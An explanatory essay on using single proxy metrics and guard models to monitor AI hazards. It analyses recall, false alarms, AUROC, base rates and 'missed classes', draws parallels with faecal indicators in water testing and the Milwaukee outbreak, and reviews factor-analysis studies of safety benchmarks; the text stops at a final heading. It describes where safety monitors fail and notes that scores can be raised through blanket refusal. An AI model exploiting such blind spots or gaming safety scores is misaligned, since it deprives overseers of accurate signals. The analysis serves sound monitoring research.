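# Using one proxy metric to monitor several kinds of AI hazard

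## Hazards, monitors and proxy metrics

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure because it is cheaper or faster to measure than the thing they care about. For AI developers and regulators, that thing is usually a hazard. For example, a language model (a program that answers requests in text) might explain how to culture a pathogen or invent a criminal record for a living person. Nobody can check every reply for every such event, so developers build monitors, which compute a proxy metric and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Very often, one monitor with one metric has to cover a dozen quite different hazards.

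Automated monitors are appealing largely because they require less human labour. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that human raters usually give the best labels, but human rating does not scale and is hard to repeat. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,270 harmful prompts, each written in six varieties of Arabic. Testing one language model on all of them produces 49,620 replies and, because three automated monitors read every reply, 148,860 verdicts. By comparison, human experts labelled 1,440 replies in total from three language models, and the two experts who read each reply agreed on its safety only 86% of the time.

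A monitor that blocks harmful replies must also classify them before the user reads them, which rules out review by a panel of experts. Harmful requests are also rare. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) takes its estimates of how common each hazard is from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Self-harm comes up in about 5 requests in 10,000, and hate or toxicity in about 14. Someone reading at random would have to read about 200,000 requests to find 100 about self-harm. A proxy metric that is easy to compute can help them choose which requests to read first.

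### Hazard classes

A hazard class is a group of harms that have a common cause or content. The most developed public list of these classes comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that runs AILuminate, a standard safety test for chatbots. MLCommons follows the OECD in defining a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presented an early version of the list, with thirteen categories and tests for only seven. The current version has twelve categories and tests for all of them.

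Five of the twelve hazards are physical, meaning they can lead to bodily harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive). Another five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy violations and intellectual property violations. The last two, sexual content and specialized advice, depend on context. For example, erotic fiction may be the main purpose of one product but unacceptable in an app for children.

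How we choose to divide hazards into classes affects what a monitor's results mean. "Nonviolent crimes" includes arson, money laundering, labour trafficking and hacking. A monitor could catch nearly all the fraud in that class and none of the hacking, and its overall result for the class would be middling. Classes also overlap. A reply that endorses violence against an ethnic group belongs under both hate and violent crimes, but AILuminate assigns every unsafe reply to the category of the prompt that produced it. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification.

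The oddest hazard class is specialized advice, which covers medical, legal, financial and electoral advice. The MLCommons rules accept such advice if it carries a disclaimer, and raters ignore whether it is true, so a wrong drug dose with a disclaimer passes. Abdelnasser and colleagues, who otherwise adopted the MLCommons list, dropped this class on the ground that current automated monitors cannot reliably assess disclaimers. That decision is defensible for a benchmark, but it means that the limits of the monitors determined which hazards stayed on the list.

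MLCommons restricts the test to hazards in the content of a single reply. This excludes bias, which shows up only over longer or repeated interactions. The test's list of hazards also has no entry for an AI system that deceives its operator or misuses its access to a computer.

### Models, requests and runs

People attach proxy metrics to three different units, and much confusion comes from carrying a result from one unit to another.

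The largest unit is the whole model, where the decision is whether to release, buy or permit it. At this level, AILuminate gives a system 12,000 confidential prompts, a thousand per hazard category, and divides the percentage of replies that break the rules by the percentage for a reference system. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 is graded "Good", and a ratio of 3 or more is graded "Poor". Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, is another proxy at this level and takes even less work to measure.

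A whole-model grade holds only for the conditions of the test. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in standard use, but every model tested did worse on prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, describe such scores as proxies of proxies because designers first turn an idea like toxicity into a set of prompts, then reduce the replies to a number. A drop in that number does not necessarily mean a proportional drop in harm.

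A second unit is the single request or reply, which the monitor usually classifies while the service is running. The monitor may be a guard model, a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, or an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal numerical state as it runs.

The third is a long run of actions, such as the commands an AI agent runs and the files it opens during a task. Listing the files in a folder, compressing them and uploading the archive are each harmless, but doing all three in sequence with someone else's customer records is theft. A monitor that scores each step on its own may find nothing to flag. Public tests offer little help with this unit, since Yu and colleagues found that 143 of their 210 benchmarks (68%) rely on isolated single exchanges.

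### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

A few statistics describe how well a monitor performs. The table shows an invented monitor that scores each reply for harm from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm at 0.5 or above.

| Replies | Harm scores | Flagged at 0.5 | AUROC against the harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with hacking | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.65 | 4 of 4 | 0.94 |
| False medical claims | 0.60, 0.35, 0.25, 0.10 | 1 of 4 | 0.56 |
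| Harmless | 0.70, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 | 1 of 4 | – |

Recall is the share of hazardous cases that the monitor flags, which here is 5 of 8, or 62.5%. Class recall is the same share within one hazard class. It is 100% for hacking and 25% for false medical claims. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, which here is 1 of 4, or 25%.

All these figures depend on the threshold, the score at which the monitor flags a reply. Lowering it to 0.22 would raise recall on the medical claims to 75%, but the monitor would then flag half of the harmless replies. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random hazardous case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For hacking, it is computed by comparing each of the four hacking replies with each of the four harmless ones. The hacking reply scores higher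 in 15 of the 16 pairs, which gives 0.94. For the medical claims, the count is 9 of 16, or 0.56. Pooling the two classes gives 24 of 32, or 0.75, which looks respectable even though the monitor is barely better than chance on the medical claims.

The medical claims in the table are a missed class, meaning a hazard class in which recall is close to the false-alarm rate, so an alarm carries almost no information about that hazard. Real monitors also have missed classes. The guard model Llama Guard 4 was tested on Arabic replies that human experts labelled for Abdelnasser and colleagues. It caught 2 of the 42 unsafe replies to prompts in the hate category, and the published percentages imply that it also flagged 5 of the 78 safe replies to such prompts. The counts are small, and the true recall could plausibly be as high as 16%, but they give no evidence that the monitor could distinguish hateful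 replies from the rest.

### Ranking models and catching harmful replies

A monitor can be poor at judging single replies and still put whole models in the right order. The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a share *p* of a model's replies is harmful, and the monitor has recall *R* and false-alarm rate *F*. The share of replies that it flags is then

flagged share = *F* + (*R* − *F*) × *p*

With *R* at 25% and *F* at 4%, each extra percentage point of harmful replies adds about 0.2 points to the flagged share. That difference is easy to see over thousands of prompts, so the more harmful model has a higher flagged share even though the monitor misses three in four harmful replies.

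Abdelnasser and colleagues' data fit this well. On replies labelled by human experts, the guard model Qwen3Guard had a recall of 89.0% and Llama Guard 4 had 23.4%, but both ranked three Arabic language models in the same order. Qwen3Guard flagged 4.4% of replies from ALLaM 2, 9.2% from Fanar 2 and 19.8% from Karnak 1, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 1.5%, 2.7% and 8.8%. A third guard model, PolyGuard, reversed the order and made Karnak 1 look safest. Its recall was 6.7% and its false-alarm rate, calculated from the published counts, was about 2.5%, so *R* − *F* was nearly zero and gave almost no basis for ranking the models. The evidence is thin. Two monitors would rank three models identically by chance one time in six, and the expert-labelled sample deliberately included many replies that at least one monitor had flagged, so its recall figures do not carry over to ordinary traffic.

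Research on language models that judge answer quality rather than harm has also found them more reliable for ranking models than for single verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2024) reports that several judges ranked nine models much as people did, even though their scores differed markedly from people's. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), which studies judges on mathematical problems, recommends using them to compare models but advises against relying on their individual verdicts in high-stakes fields.

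This is not reliable, though. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judge models decide 4,000 contests between chatbots that users had already voted on. Every judge had low agreement with the individual votes (a median of 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Two of the judges, at 0.27 and 0.30, still ranked the nine chatbots almost as the users did, each with a rank correlation of 0.89. The other three had correlations of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.17. Han and Kim had preregistered a prediction that the median correlation would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. A high correlation can also overstate how useful a judge is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that high correlations are easier to reach when the systems being compared differ widely, whereas practitioners often need to tell a few good ones apart.

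The formula assumes that *R* and *F* are the same for every model, and rankings can be wrong when they differ. If one model's harmful replies fall mostly in a class that the monitor misses, its *R* is lower than the other model's, and it can appear safer even if it is more dangerous.

A grade can mislead even when error rates are equal. AILuminate's automated evaluator is designed to lean towards false alarms, and Ghosh and colleagues argue that this has little effect on grades because the reference system's score has the same bias. This is only partly true, because false alarms add a similar amount to both scores and so pull their ratio towards 1. If a system breaks the rules in 2% of replies and the reference does so in 1%, an evaluator with perfect recall and a 5% false-alarm rate will give them scores of 6.9% and about 6%. The ratio drops from 2 to 1.16, and the system is graded "Good"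 when it should be "Fair".

### What an alarm is worth when hazards are rare

For single requests, the difficulty is the base rate, the share of all requests that are hazardous. When it is low, even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is hazardous, and that a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million requests, 100 are hazardous and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is 9,999. Of the 10,089 alarms in total, 90 are real, or about 1 in 112.

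Better recall hardly helps, because even if the monitor caught all 100 hazardous requests, only 1 in 101 of its alarms would be real. To make half the alarms real at 90% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. The alarms are still useful to a reviewer, who would find a real case about every 112 requests by working through them, compared with every 10,000 by reading at random. But the monitor cannot safely act alone at these rates, for instance by suspending accounts, because 111 of every 112 suspensions would hit someone harmless.

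The share of alarms that are real therefore varies from class to class, even if the monitor is equally good at all of them. At the WildChat rate for self-harm, 5 in 10,000, about 1 alarm in 23 would be real. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, 85% of alarms would be real for sexual content, which Yu and colleagues put at about 6% of requests. AUROC does not reflect this difference, because it does not depend on the base rate.

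In practice, no monitor is equally good at every hazard class, so users of a proxy need to establish which classes it carries information about. It carries information about a class if hazardous cases in that class tend to score higher than harmless ones. This means a class AUROC above 0.5 and, at the threshold in use, a class recall clearly above the false-alarm rate. Pooled figures cannot show which classes meet these criteria, as the 0.75 in the invented example showed. Finding out requires labelled examples from every class, including the rare ones, and people use proxies because labelling is expensive.

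## Why one measurement can indicate several hazards

One measurement can indicate several hazards if some condition produces or accompanies all of them and also changes the measurement. Water testing is the classic example. Sewage can contain the agents of typhoid, dysentery, hepatitis A and many other diseases, and testing a reservoir for each of them would be slow and expensive. But most of these pathogens reach the water in faeces, which also contain huge numbers of mostly harmless bacteria that grow readily in a dish, so a laboratory can test for those instead.

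Microbiologists call these bacteria faecal indicators. The usual ones are coliforms (a broad group that lives in the gut and also in soil), *E. coli* (a coliform that lives mainly in the gut) and enterococci. Typically, a technician draws 100 millilitres of water through a fine filter, lays the filter on a nutrient medium and counts the colonies a day later. According to a review of disease outbreaks from 1993 and 1994 by the CDC, the US public health agency, the rule for drinking water allowed coliforms in no more than 5% of the samples a supplier took each month.

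These bacteria are easy to find because there are so many of them. *Relationships between Microbial Indicators and Pathogens in Recreational Water Settings* (Korajkic, McMinn and Harwood, 2018) reports between 100,000 and a billion per gram of human faeces. Everyone sheds them all the time, whereas only infected people shed a given pathogen. A positive culture therefore means that the water could contain pathogens, but it cannot show whether any are present or which ones.

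### What makes a good indicator

A good indicator comes from the same source as the pathogens and from few others. It persists in the environment at least as long as they do. If it died sooner, water could test clean and still make people ill. Treatment removes it at about the same rate as it removes the pathogens. It is also easier to detect than they are, usually because it is more abundant.

People use an indicator because it is easy to detect. A clean result is evidence that a given pathogen is absent only if the indicator and that pathogen come from the same source, survive about as long, and are removed about as easily. *E. coli* resembles *Salmonella*, another gut bacterium that chlorine kills easily. It is much less like a virus a small fraction of its size, or a parasite that travels inside a tough shell.

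### Class recall under a common cause

The common-cause account leads to a formula for class recall. Every hazardous case in class *k* either has the cause or lacks it, so

P(alarm | *k*) = P(cause | *k*) × P(alarm | cause) + P(no cause | *k*) × P(alarm | no cause)

This assumes that the alarm depends on the hazard class only through the cause. For water, this means that once we know a sample contains faeces, learning whether the pathogen in it is a virus or a bacterium does not change the chance of a positive culture.

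Suppose the culture is positive for 95% of samples that contain faeces and 1% of samples that don't. The table applies the formula to three invented classes of pathogen.

| Hazard class | Cases with faeces in the water | Calculation | Class recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens that come almost entirely from faeces | 98% | 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.01 | 93% |
| Pathogens with a second major source, such as skin | 60% | 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.01 | 57% |
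| Pathogens that grow in the plumbing | 5% | 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.01 | 6% |

The same test, with the same threshold, is excellent for one class and nearly useless for another. Recall pooled over all three classes would depend heavily on how many cases of each were in the sample. Improving the test would barely help detect the plumbing pathogens. Even if the culture detected faeces every time, recall for these pathogens would rise only from 5.7% to 6.0%, because 95% of those cases involve no faeces.

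The formula also gives the false-alarm rate, if we apply it to harmless samples. Subtracting one from the other leaves

class recall − false-alarm rate = 0.94 × [P(cause | *k*) − P(cause | harmless)]

where 0.94 is the difference between 95% and 1%. A class is therefore a missed class when the cause is about as common in harmless cases as in that class. If 5% of harmless samples contain faeces, this is true of the plumbing pathogens. If 60% do, as might happen downstream of a cattle farm, it is also true of the middle class, whose recall is still 57%.

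An AI monitor that responds to malicious intent could catch requests for help with hacking and weapons, since many people who make such requests mean harm. It would probably miss false medical claims, which a model can make to a user who has no bad intentions.

### How the link breaks

The indicator may have another source. *Klebsiella*, a relative of *E. coli*, lives on wood and bark as well as in the gut, and the standard test counts it as a faecal coliform. *Water Microbiology. Bacterial Pathogens and Water* reports that Caplenas and Kanarek studied pulp and paper mills in Wisconsin and found that *Klebsiella* made up as much as 84% of the "faecal coliforms" in untreated wastewater, and as much as 90% after treatment. The treatment had reduced the real faecal bacteria, but *Klebsiella* multiplied in the wastewater and kept the count high. A second source like this raises P(alarm | no cause)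 in the formula. As that probability approaches P(alarm | cause), an alarm gives less and less information about any class.

A hazard can also come from a source that the proxy doesn't track. Korajkic and colleagues cite two Italian studies of swimming pools that met the limits for *E. coli*, enterococci and two other bacteria. One study found papillomaviruses in 64% of its samples, and the other found *Simkania negevensis*, a relative of *Chlamydia*, in nearly 43%. Papillomaviruses come off people's skin, so a low count of gut bacteria is poor evidence that the viruses are absent.

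Differences in survival are harder to establish because few experiments have compared indicators and pathogens under the same conditions, and their results conflict. Sunlight, salt, temperature and microbial predators all affect how long an organism lasts in open water. In one study that Korajkic and colleagues cite, a dangerous strain of *E. coli* outlived the indicator bacteria in fresh water. In another, it outlived them in the sediment but not in the water above. A third found no difference in decay between the indicators and three pathogens, including a virus.

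Water treatment can break the link between indicator and hazard even when both come from the same source. Chlorine kills coliforms easily, but *Cryptosporidium*, a single-celled parasite that causes severe diarrhoea, travels through water as an oocyst, whose thick wall resists chlorine. Suppose that 98% of *Cryptosporidium* cases involve faeces, but that chlorine has killed the indicator bacteria in four out of five of those cases. For *Cryptosporidium*, P(alarm | cause) then falls from 0.95 to 0.19, and recall falls from 93% to 19%. The formula's assumption fails because the alarm now depends on which pathogen the faeces contained.

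The CDC's data on outbreaks in 1993 and 1994 fit this explanation. Investigators found coliforms in the water in 11 of 12 outbreaks with a bacterial or unknown agent (92%), but in only 5 of 9 outbreaks caused by protozoa such as *Cryptosporidium* (56%). Among the protozoan outbreaks, they found coliforms in all three with untreated water but in only two of the six with chlorinated water. The numbers are small, and chance alone would produce gaps this wide about one time in ten.

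### The Milwaukee outbreak

One of those outbreaks was in Milwaukee, Wisconsin. On 5 April 1993, reports described widespread stomach illness, with many people absent from school and work. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, investigators surveyed diarrhoea cases in nursing homes, whose residents stay in one place, and found that the cases were concentrated on the city's south side. This pointed to the Howard Avenue water treatment plant, which shut down on 9 April.

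*A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection* (1994) reports that investigators found oocysts in ice that people had made in southern Milwaukee during those weeks. Clinical laboratories were finding *Cryptosporidium* in patients more than 100 times as often as before. From a survey of random telephone numbers in Milwaukee and four surrounding counties, the investigators estimated that the outbreak had given 403,000 people watery diarrhoea. This figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated from what respondents remembered, but the scale is not in doubt. According to the CDC, 4,400 people were hospitalised. *Costs of Illness in the 1993 Waterborne Cryptosporidium Outbreak, Milwaukee, Wisconsin* (Corso, Kramer and colleagues, 2003) estimated the cost at $96.2 million, two-thirds of it in lost productivity.

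The treated water had met every quality standard then in force, including the one for coliforms, but nobody routinely tested for the parasite. According to the City of Milwaukee, in 1993 there was no established method for detecting it in water, no local laboratory that could test for it and no legal requirement to do so.

A clean coliform result was still good evidence about bacterial disease. Laboratories isolated other gut pathogens at a stable rate throughout the outbreak, as one would expect if the chlorine was still killing bacteria. The mistake was to treat the coliform result as evidence about all waterborne disease.

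Turbidity, the cloudiness of the water, is another inexpensive measurement, and it did rise markedly at the southern plant from 23 March, nearly two weeks before the reports of mass illness. Chlorine does little to oocysts, so the plant's filters were the main barrier against them. A failing filter lets through both oocysts and the particles that make water cloudy. Turbidity and *Cryptosporidium* therefore had a common cause that coliforms in chlorinated water did not share. But the water still met the standards, so the rise was not a violation.

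Turbidity is not always the better proxy. *Dose-response relationships for environmentally mediated infectious disease transmission models* notes that it predicts pathogens poorly in general, but much better when the event that contaminates the water also makes it cloudy. Because oocysts in Milwaukee's water were measured directly on only two days, the paper estimates their number from daily turbidity readings, assuming a linear relationship. That assumption is reasonable for a filter failure, but not for a river that turns cloudy with clean silt.

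### Evidence from groundwater and bathing water

Studies of untreated groundwater show how indicators and pathogens are related without chlorine. *Contamination of Groundwater Systems in the US and Canada by Enteric Pathogens* (Hynds, Thomas and Pintar, 2014) pooled 55 studies from 1990 to 2013, in which 87% of the samples were untreated. Twenty-five of the studies tested for both indicators and pathogens. Hynds and colleagues used rank correlations to compare the percentage of wells with each indicator to the percentage with pathogens. A value of 1 would mean that sources with more of one always had more of the other, and 0 would mean no relationship.

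| Pathogens | Indicator | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | *E. coli* | −0.16 | 0.27 |
| All | Enterococci | −0.44 | 0.006 |
| Bacteria | *E. coli* | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Protozoa | Enterococci | 0.87 | 0.026 |
| Viruses | Enterococci | −0.49 | 0.023 |

In groundwater, *E. coli* correlates fairly strongly with bacterial pathogens but seems uninformative about pathogens as a whole. Hynds and colleagues found no correlation between viruses and either *E. coli* or total coliforms, the two most common groundwater indicators. A likely reason is that viruses are small enough to pass through soil that holds back bacteria, so the ground removes the indicator and leaves the hazard. Bacterial pathogens seem to have entered mainly through faults in the wells, since every source that contained them was poorly designed or built.

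These correlations need caution because they compare whole studies rather than individual samples, and researchers chose their wells for very different reasons, often because people nearby were already ill. A negative correlation between studies does not mean that viruses are less common in a given well when enterococci are present. The 0.87 correlation for protozoa is also uncertain, because a correlation that large with a p-value of 0.026 implies only about six data points.

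Korajkic and colleagues reviewed 73 papers on lakes, rivers, beaches and pools in 25 countries. The papers contained 126 comparisons between indicators and pathogens. Of these, 30 showed a statistically significant relationship and 44 did not; the papers did not report significance for the other 52. Significant relationships were more common in fresh water than in the sea. In both, the indicator bacteria were related to viruses less often than to bacterial pathogens. Relationships also tended to appear after rain or sewage spills, when a single source of pollution probably dominated the water.

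Counting significant results is crude because a small study can easily miss a real relationship, and the review gives no pooled correlation. Researchers detected indicator bacteria in 94% of samples but each group of pathogens in only about 30%. The presence of the indicator is therefore hardly any help in telling dangerous water from safe water, and many apparent absences of a pathogen may be failures to detect it. Korajkic and colleagues accept that this could explain much of the disconnect between indicators and pathogens.

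The review found more support for the indicators in studies of illness. In 10 of 17 studies that followed bathers, enterococci correlated with illness. Six of the 17 also measured pathogens. All six found a relationship between an indicator and illness, but only one found that the pathogens were related to either the indicator or illness. Pathogens were so scarce in the samples that the indicators predicted illness better than direct measurements of pathogens did. Nearly all the correlations with illness came from water with a known source of contamination or from periods of wet weather, so they provide little evidence about cleaner sites.

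### Carbon dioxide in indoor air

Carbon dioxide can also indicate several hazards in buildings. Exhaled air is about 4% carbon dioxide, roughly 100 times the concentration outdoors. If a room's level is 800 parts per million above the outdoor level, someone has already breathed about 2% of its air. Influenza, measles, tuberculosis and COVID-19 all spread in exhaled air, so one cheap sensor gives some information about the risk of each.

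A carbon dioxide sensor stops tracking the risk of airborne infection when someone switches on an air filter. The filter removes the particles that carry viruses and bacteria but lets carbon dioxide through, so the risk falls while the reading stays the same. Chlorine in Milwaukee's water had the opposite effect, removing the coliform bacteria used as an indicator but leaving the parasite *Cryptosporidium*. Installing a filter therefore doesn't help a landlord meet a carbon dioxide limit, while adding chlorine helps a water company meet a coliform limit even though it does little to the parasite.

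### Separate indicators for bacteria, viruses and protozoa

After these failures, water monitoring no longer relied on a single indicator. A 2006 US rule requires public water systems to monitor their source water directly for *Cryptosporidium*. Testing directly for every pathogen would bring back the original problem of cost, so another approach is to use a separate indicator for each broad class of pathogen.

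North Carolina uses a different indicator organism for each class of pathogen in its rules for reclaimed wastewater, which can make up as much as 20% of the water going into a drinking-water plant (Bailey, Hopkins and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Fecal Indicator and Pathogen Relationships in Sewage Impacted Surface Waters*). Treatment must reduce *E. coli*, which represents bacteria, by a factor of a million. It must reduce coliphages, which represent human viruses, by a factor of 100,000. Coliphages are viruses that infect *E. coli*, so they are closer to human viruses in size and structure than *E. coli* is. Treatment must also reduce *Clostridium perfringens*, which represents protozoa, by a factor of 10,000. This gut bacterium has tough spores that withstand disinfection much better than *E. coli* does.

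Bailey and colleagues tested how well such indicators track pathogens in 22 surface water samples from five sites. Total coliforms correlated moderately with *Salmonella* (0.51). Coliphages, the viral indicators, tracked adenoviruses poorly. Adenoviruses, which cause respiratory and stomach infections, were in nine samples. Seven of those also contained coliphages (78% recall), but the published percentages imply that about 10 of the 13 samples without adenoviruses did too (a 77% false-alarm rate). Adenoviruses are therefore a missed class even for an indicator meant for viruses. One subtype of coliphage was in none of the nine samples with adenoviruses.

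The result for protozoa is unclear because Bailey and colleagues report two findings that cannot both be true. They report that *Clostridium* was present in every sample that contained *Cryptosporidium*, but they also report finding *Cryptosporidium* in all the samples and *Clostridium* in only 91% of them.

These results are not strong evidence against the state's scheme, because they come from only 22 samples. The researchers searched 10 litres of water for pathogens but only 100 millilitres for indicators, and their adenovirus test counted genetic material whether or not the virus could still infect anyone. They also tested untreated surface water, whereas the state's reduction targets measure how well treatment works. An indicator that doesn't reliably show which rivers contain adenoviruses could still be good at showing whether a treatment plant removes them. Bailey and colleagues conclude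 that no single indicator is ideal and recommend testing for several organisms with several methods.

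## Whether the harms of AI systems vary together

A single safety score for a model makes sense only if some common factor makes models better or worse on many hazards at once, much as sewage puts many pathogens into the same water. General caution might be such a factor. If a common factor existed, a model that refused to help with weapons would also tend to refuse to help with fraud, and perhaps make fewer false claims, so one good test could replace many.

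Researchers have looked for a common factor behind different AI harms in two ways. Some compare models to see whether those that do well on one safety test also do well on others. Other researchers look inside a single model to see whether different kinds of harmful output depend on the same internal parts. Their results seem to conflict, since the comparisons find several separate traits, while the internal studies find that different kinds of harmful output share many of the same parts.

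### Factor analysis and item response theory

Factor analysis starts with the correlations between tests and asks whether a few unobserved quantities, called factors, could have produced them. In the simplest case there is one factor, and a model's standardised score on benchmark *k* is

score on *k* = *λₖ* × factor + noise

where *λₖ*, the loading, is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor. The correlation between any two benchmarks should then equal the product of their loadings. Three benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 with one another. The share of variance that the factor explains is the average squared loading, here 65%. If the real correlations are far from these products, one factor is not enough.

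Raw scores are a crude input, because a pass rate depends on the prompts as well as the model. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the two separately. Its two-parameter logistic formula gives the probability that a model passes a particular prompt:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, which on a safety test may just be its tendency to refuse. The prompt's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The prompt's discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply that chance changes with ability. For a prompt with *b* = 1 and *a* = 2, a model with *θ* = 0 passes 12% of the time and one with *θ* = 2 passes 88% of the time. With *a* = 0.5, the same two models pass 38% and 62% of the time, so the prompt does little to distinguish them.

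Models might pass 90% of the prompts about weapons and 60% of those about harassment because the harassment prompts are harder. That gap alone would not show that the two sets measure different traits. Evidence for different traits comes from models that do better on one set than their overall ability predicts and worse on the other.

### Eight safety benchmarks, two or three traits

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected replies from 192 language models to the 5,255 prompts in eight safety benchmarks for *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). Five of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard tests for over-refusal with harmless questions that look harmful. TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true, and Health-ORSC covers health requests whose harm depends on context. The researchers applied the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately,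 which gave every model eight ability estimates, and then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores.

One factor explained 47% of the variance but fitted the data badly, with an error of 0.32 on a standard index where anything below 0.06 counts as a close fit. Two factors explained 69% of the variance and three explained 77%. On a second index, where the usual minimum is 0.95, two factors scored 0.88 and three scored 0.97.

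The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness has three of the harmful-request benchmarks at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. It is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but correlated with contextual harm (0.65).

A correlation *r* is easier to interpret as a probability. If abilities are roughly normally distributed, the better of two models on one benchmark is also better on the other with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. The table applies this formula to some of the published correlations.

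| Benchmarks | Correlation | Chance that the better model on one is also better on the other |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (both harmful requests) | 0.89 | 85% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) and Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 70% |
| Do-Not-Answer (harmful requests) and TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 67% |
| AHB (harmful requests) and TruthfulQA | −0.56 | 31% |
| HarmBench or SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard | −0.67 to −0.77 | 22–27% |

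HarmBench is a good proxy for SORRY-Bench. Tests of refusal range from mildly helpful to misleading as proxies for the truthfulness of a model's answers. The average correlation was 0.57 within a cluster of five harm benchmarks but 0.10 across all eight, partly because OR-Bench-Hard correlates negatively with the others. A developer can therefore raise an average safety score based mostly on harmful requests by training a model to refuse more requests of every kind.

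The percentages make the number of factors seem more certain than it is. One version of the usual test gave three factors and another gave two. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted models to the individual prompts instead of the eight ability estimates, the criterion that penalises extra parameters most heavily also gave two. They regard only the finding that there are at least two factors as robust.

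The factor names are even less reliable. Do-Not-Answer, which tests refusal of harmful requests, is one of the two benchmarks in the "truthfulness" factor. The factors also closely match how the benchmarks score answers, so they may partly reflect scoring methods rather than three distinct traits. All four benchmarks in the refusal factor use a language model as the judge, and both in the contextual-harm factor look for set phrases in the reply. The two in the truthfulness factor use a small classifier and a measure of text similarity.

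TruthfulQA grading is also noisy. When the researchers gave the same model the same prompts again, the verdict changed on a median of 25% of items, compared with 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer. Averaging over 817 prompts removes much of this noise, and what remains would weaken a correlation but could not produce one of −0.56.

Measuring the factors separately need not take many prompts. The researchers built a test of 25 well-chosen prompts for each factor, or 75 in all, under 2% of the full set. On models not used to choose the prompts, the short tests' results correlated with the full rankings at 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. This weakens the argument for using a single score to reduce the amount of testing.

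### Refusal of harmful requests within HarmBench

Even if safety as a whole has several factors, refusal of harmful requests might be a single trait. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested this with results from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run from Stanford. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure such a trait, but models passed 92–94% of the items on three of them, which left too little variation to analyse. The analysis therefore used only the fourth, HarmBench, which had a pass rate of 67%, and covered 81 models and 398 prompts.

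The researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted statistical models to the rest and used log-loss to measure how well the models predicted the hidden results. Log-loss is lower when a model gives the actual results higher probabilities. The last column of the table converts it to a typical probability (the geometric mean).

| Statistical model | Held-out log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
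|---|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter formula | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, with a minimum pass rate for each prompt | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten dimensions, found from the data | 0.282–0.287 | 75% |
| Three dimensions: direct requests, requests with context, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions: one for each harm topic | 0.255 | 77% |

The 0.470 in the top row exaggerates the case against a single trait. A simpler one-dimensional formula, which gives every prompt the same discrimination, reached 0.330. The two-parameter formula includes the simpler one as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well, but judging by the published statistics, it fitted much worse. The fitting procedure probably failed. It is fairer to compare 0.322 with 0.258. That gap is smaller, but three dimensions did better than one in all five random splits of the data.

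Much of the gap comes from a hundred prompts that ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Whether it does so depends largely on what it memorised in training. Without these prompts, Stewart and colleagues found a log-loss of 0.293 with one dimension and 0.278 with two, which correspond to typical probabilities of 75% and 76% for the actual outcome. Two dimensions still did better every time, but only slightly.

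The correlations between dimensions are also decent evidence that refusal of harmful requests has a strong shared factor across quite different topics, although the paper argues against a single score. Ability on direct requests correlates at 0.785 with ability on requests embedded in a longer context. The topics other than copyright, which include chemical and biological harm, cybercrime, harassment and misinformation, mostly correlate with one another at 0.65 to 0.85. Copyright correlates with the other topics at 0.34 to 0.64.

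Even with a strong shared factor, comparisons between particular models can be misleading. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall HarmBench ability and found 13 prompts on which the two developers' models still behaved differently. When they matched the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright prompts, only one such prompt remained. A mixed score can therefore make two models look equally cautious when they are cautious about different things. But the comparison covered only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, which are not independent cases because models from the same developer share much of their training.

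### Capability scores agree more than safety scores

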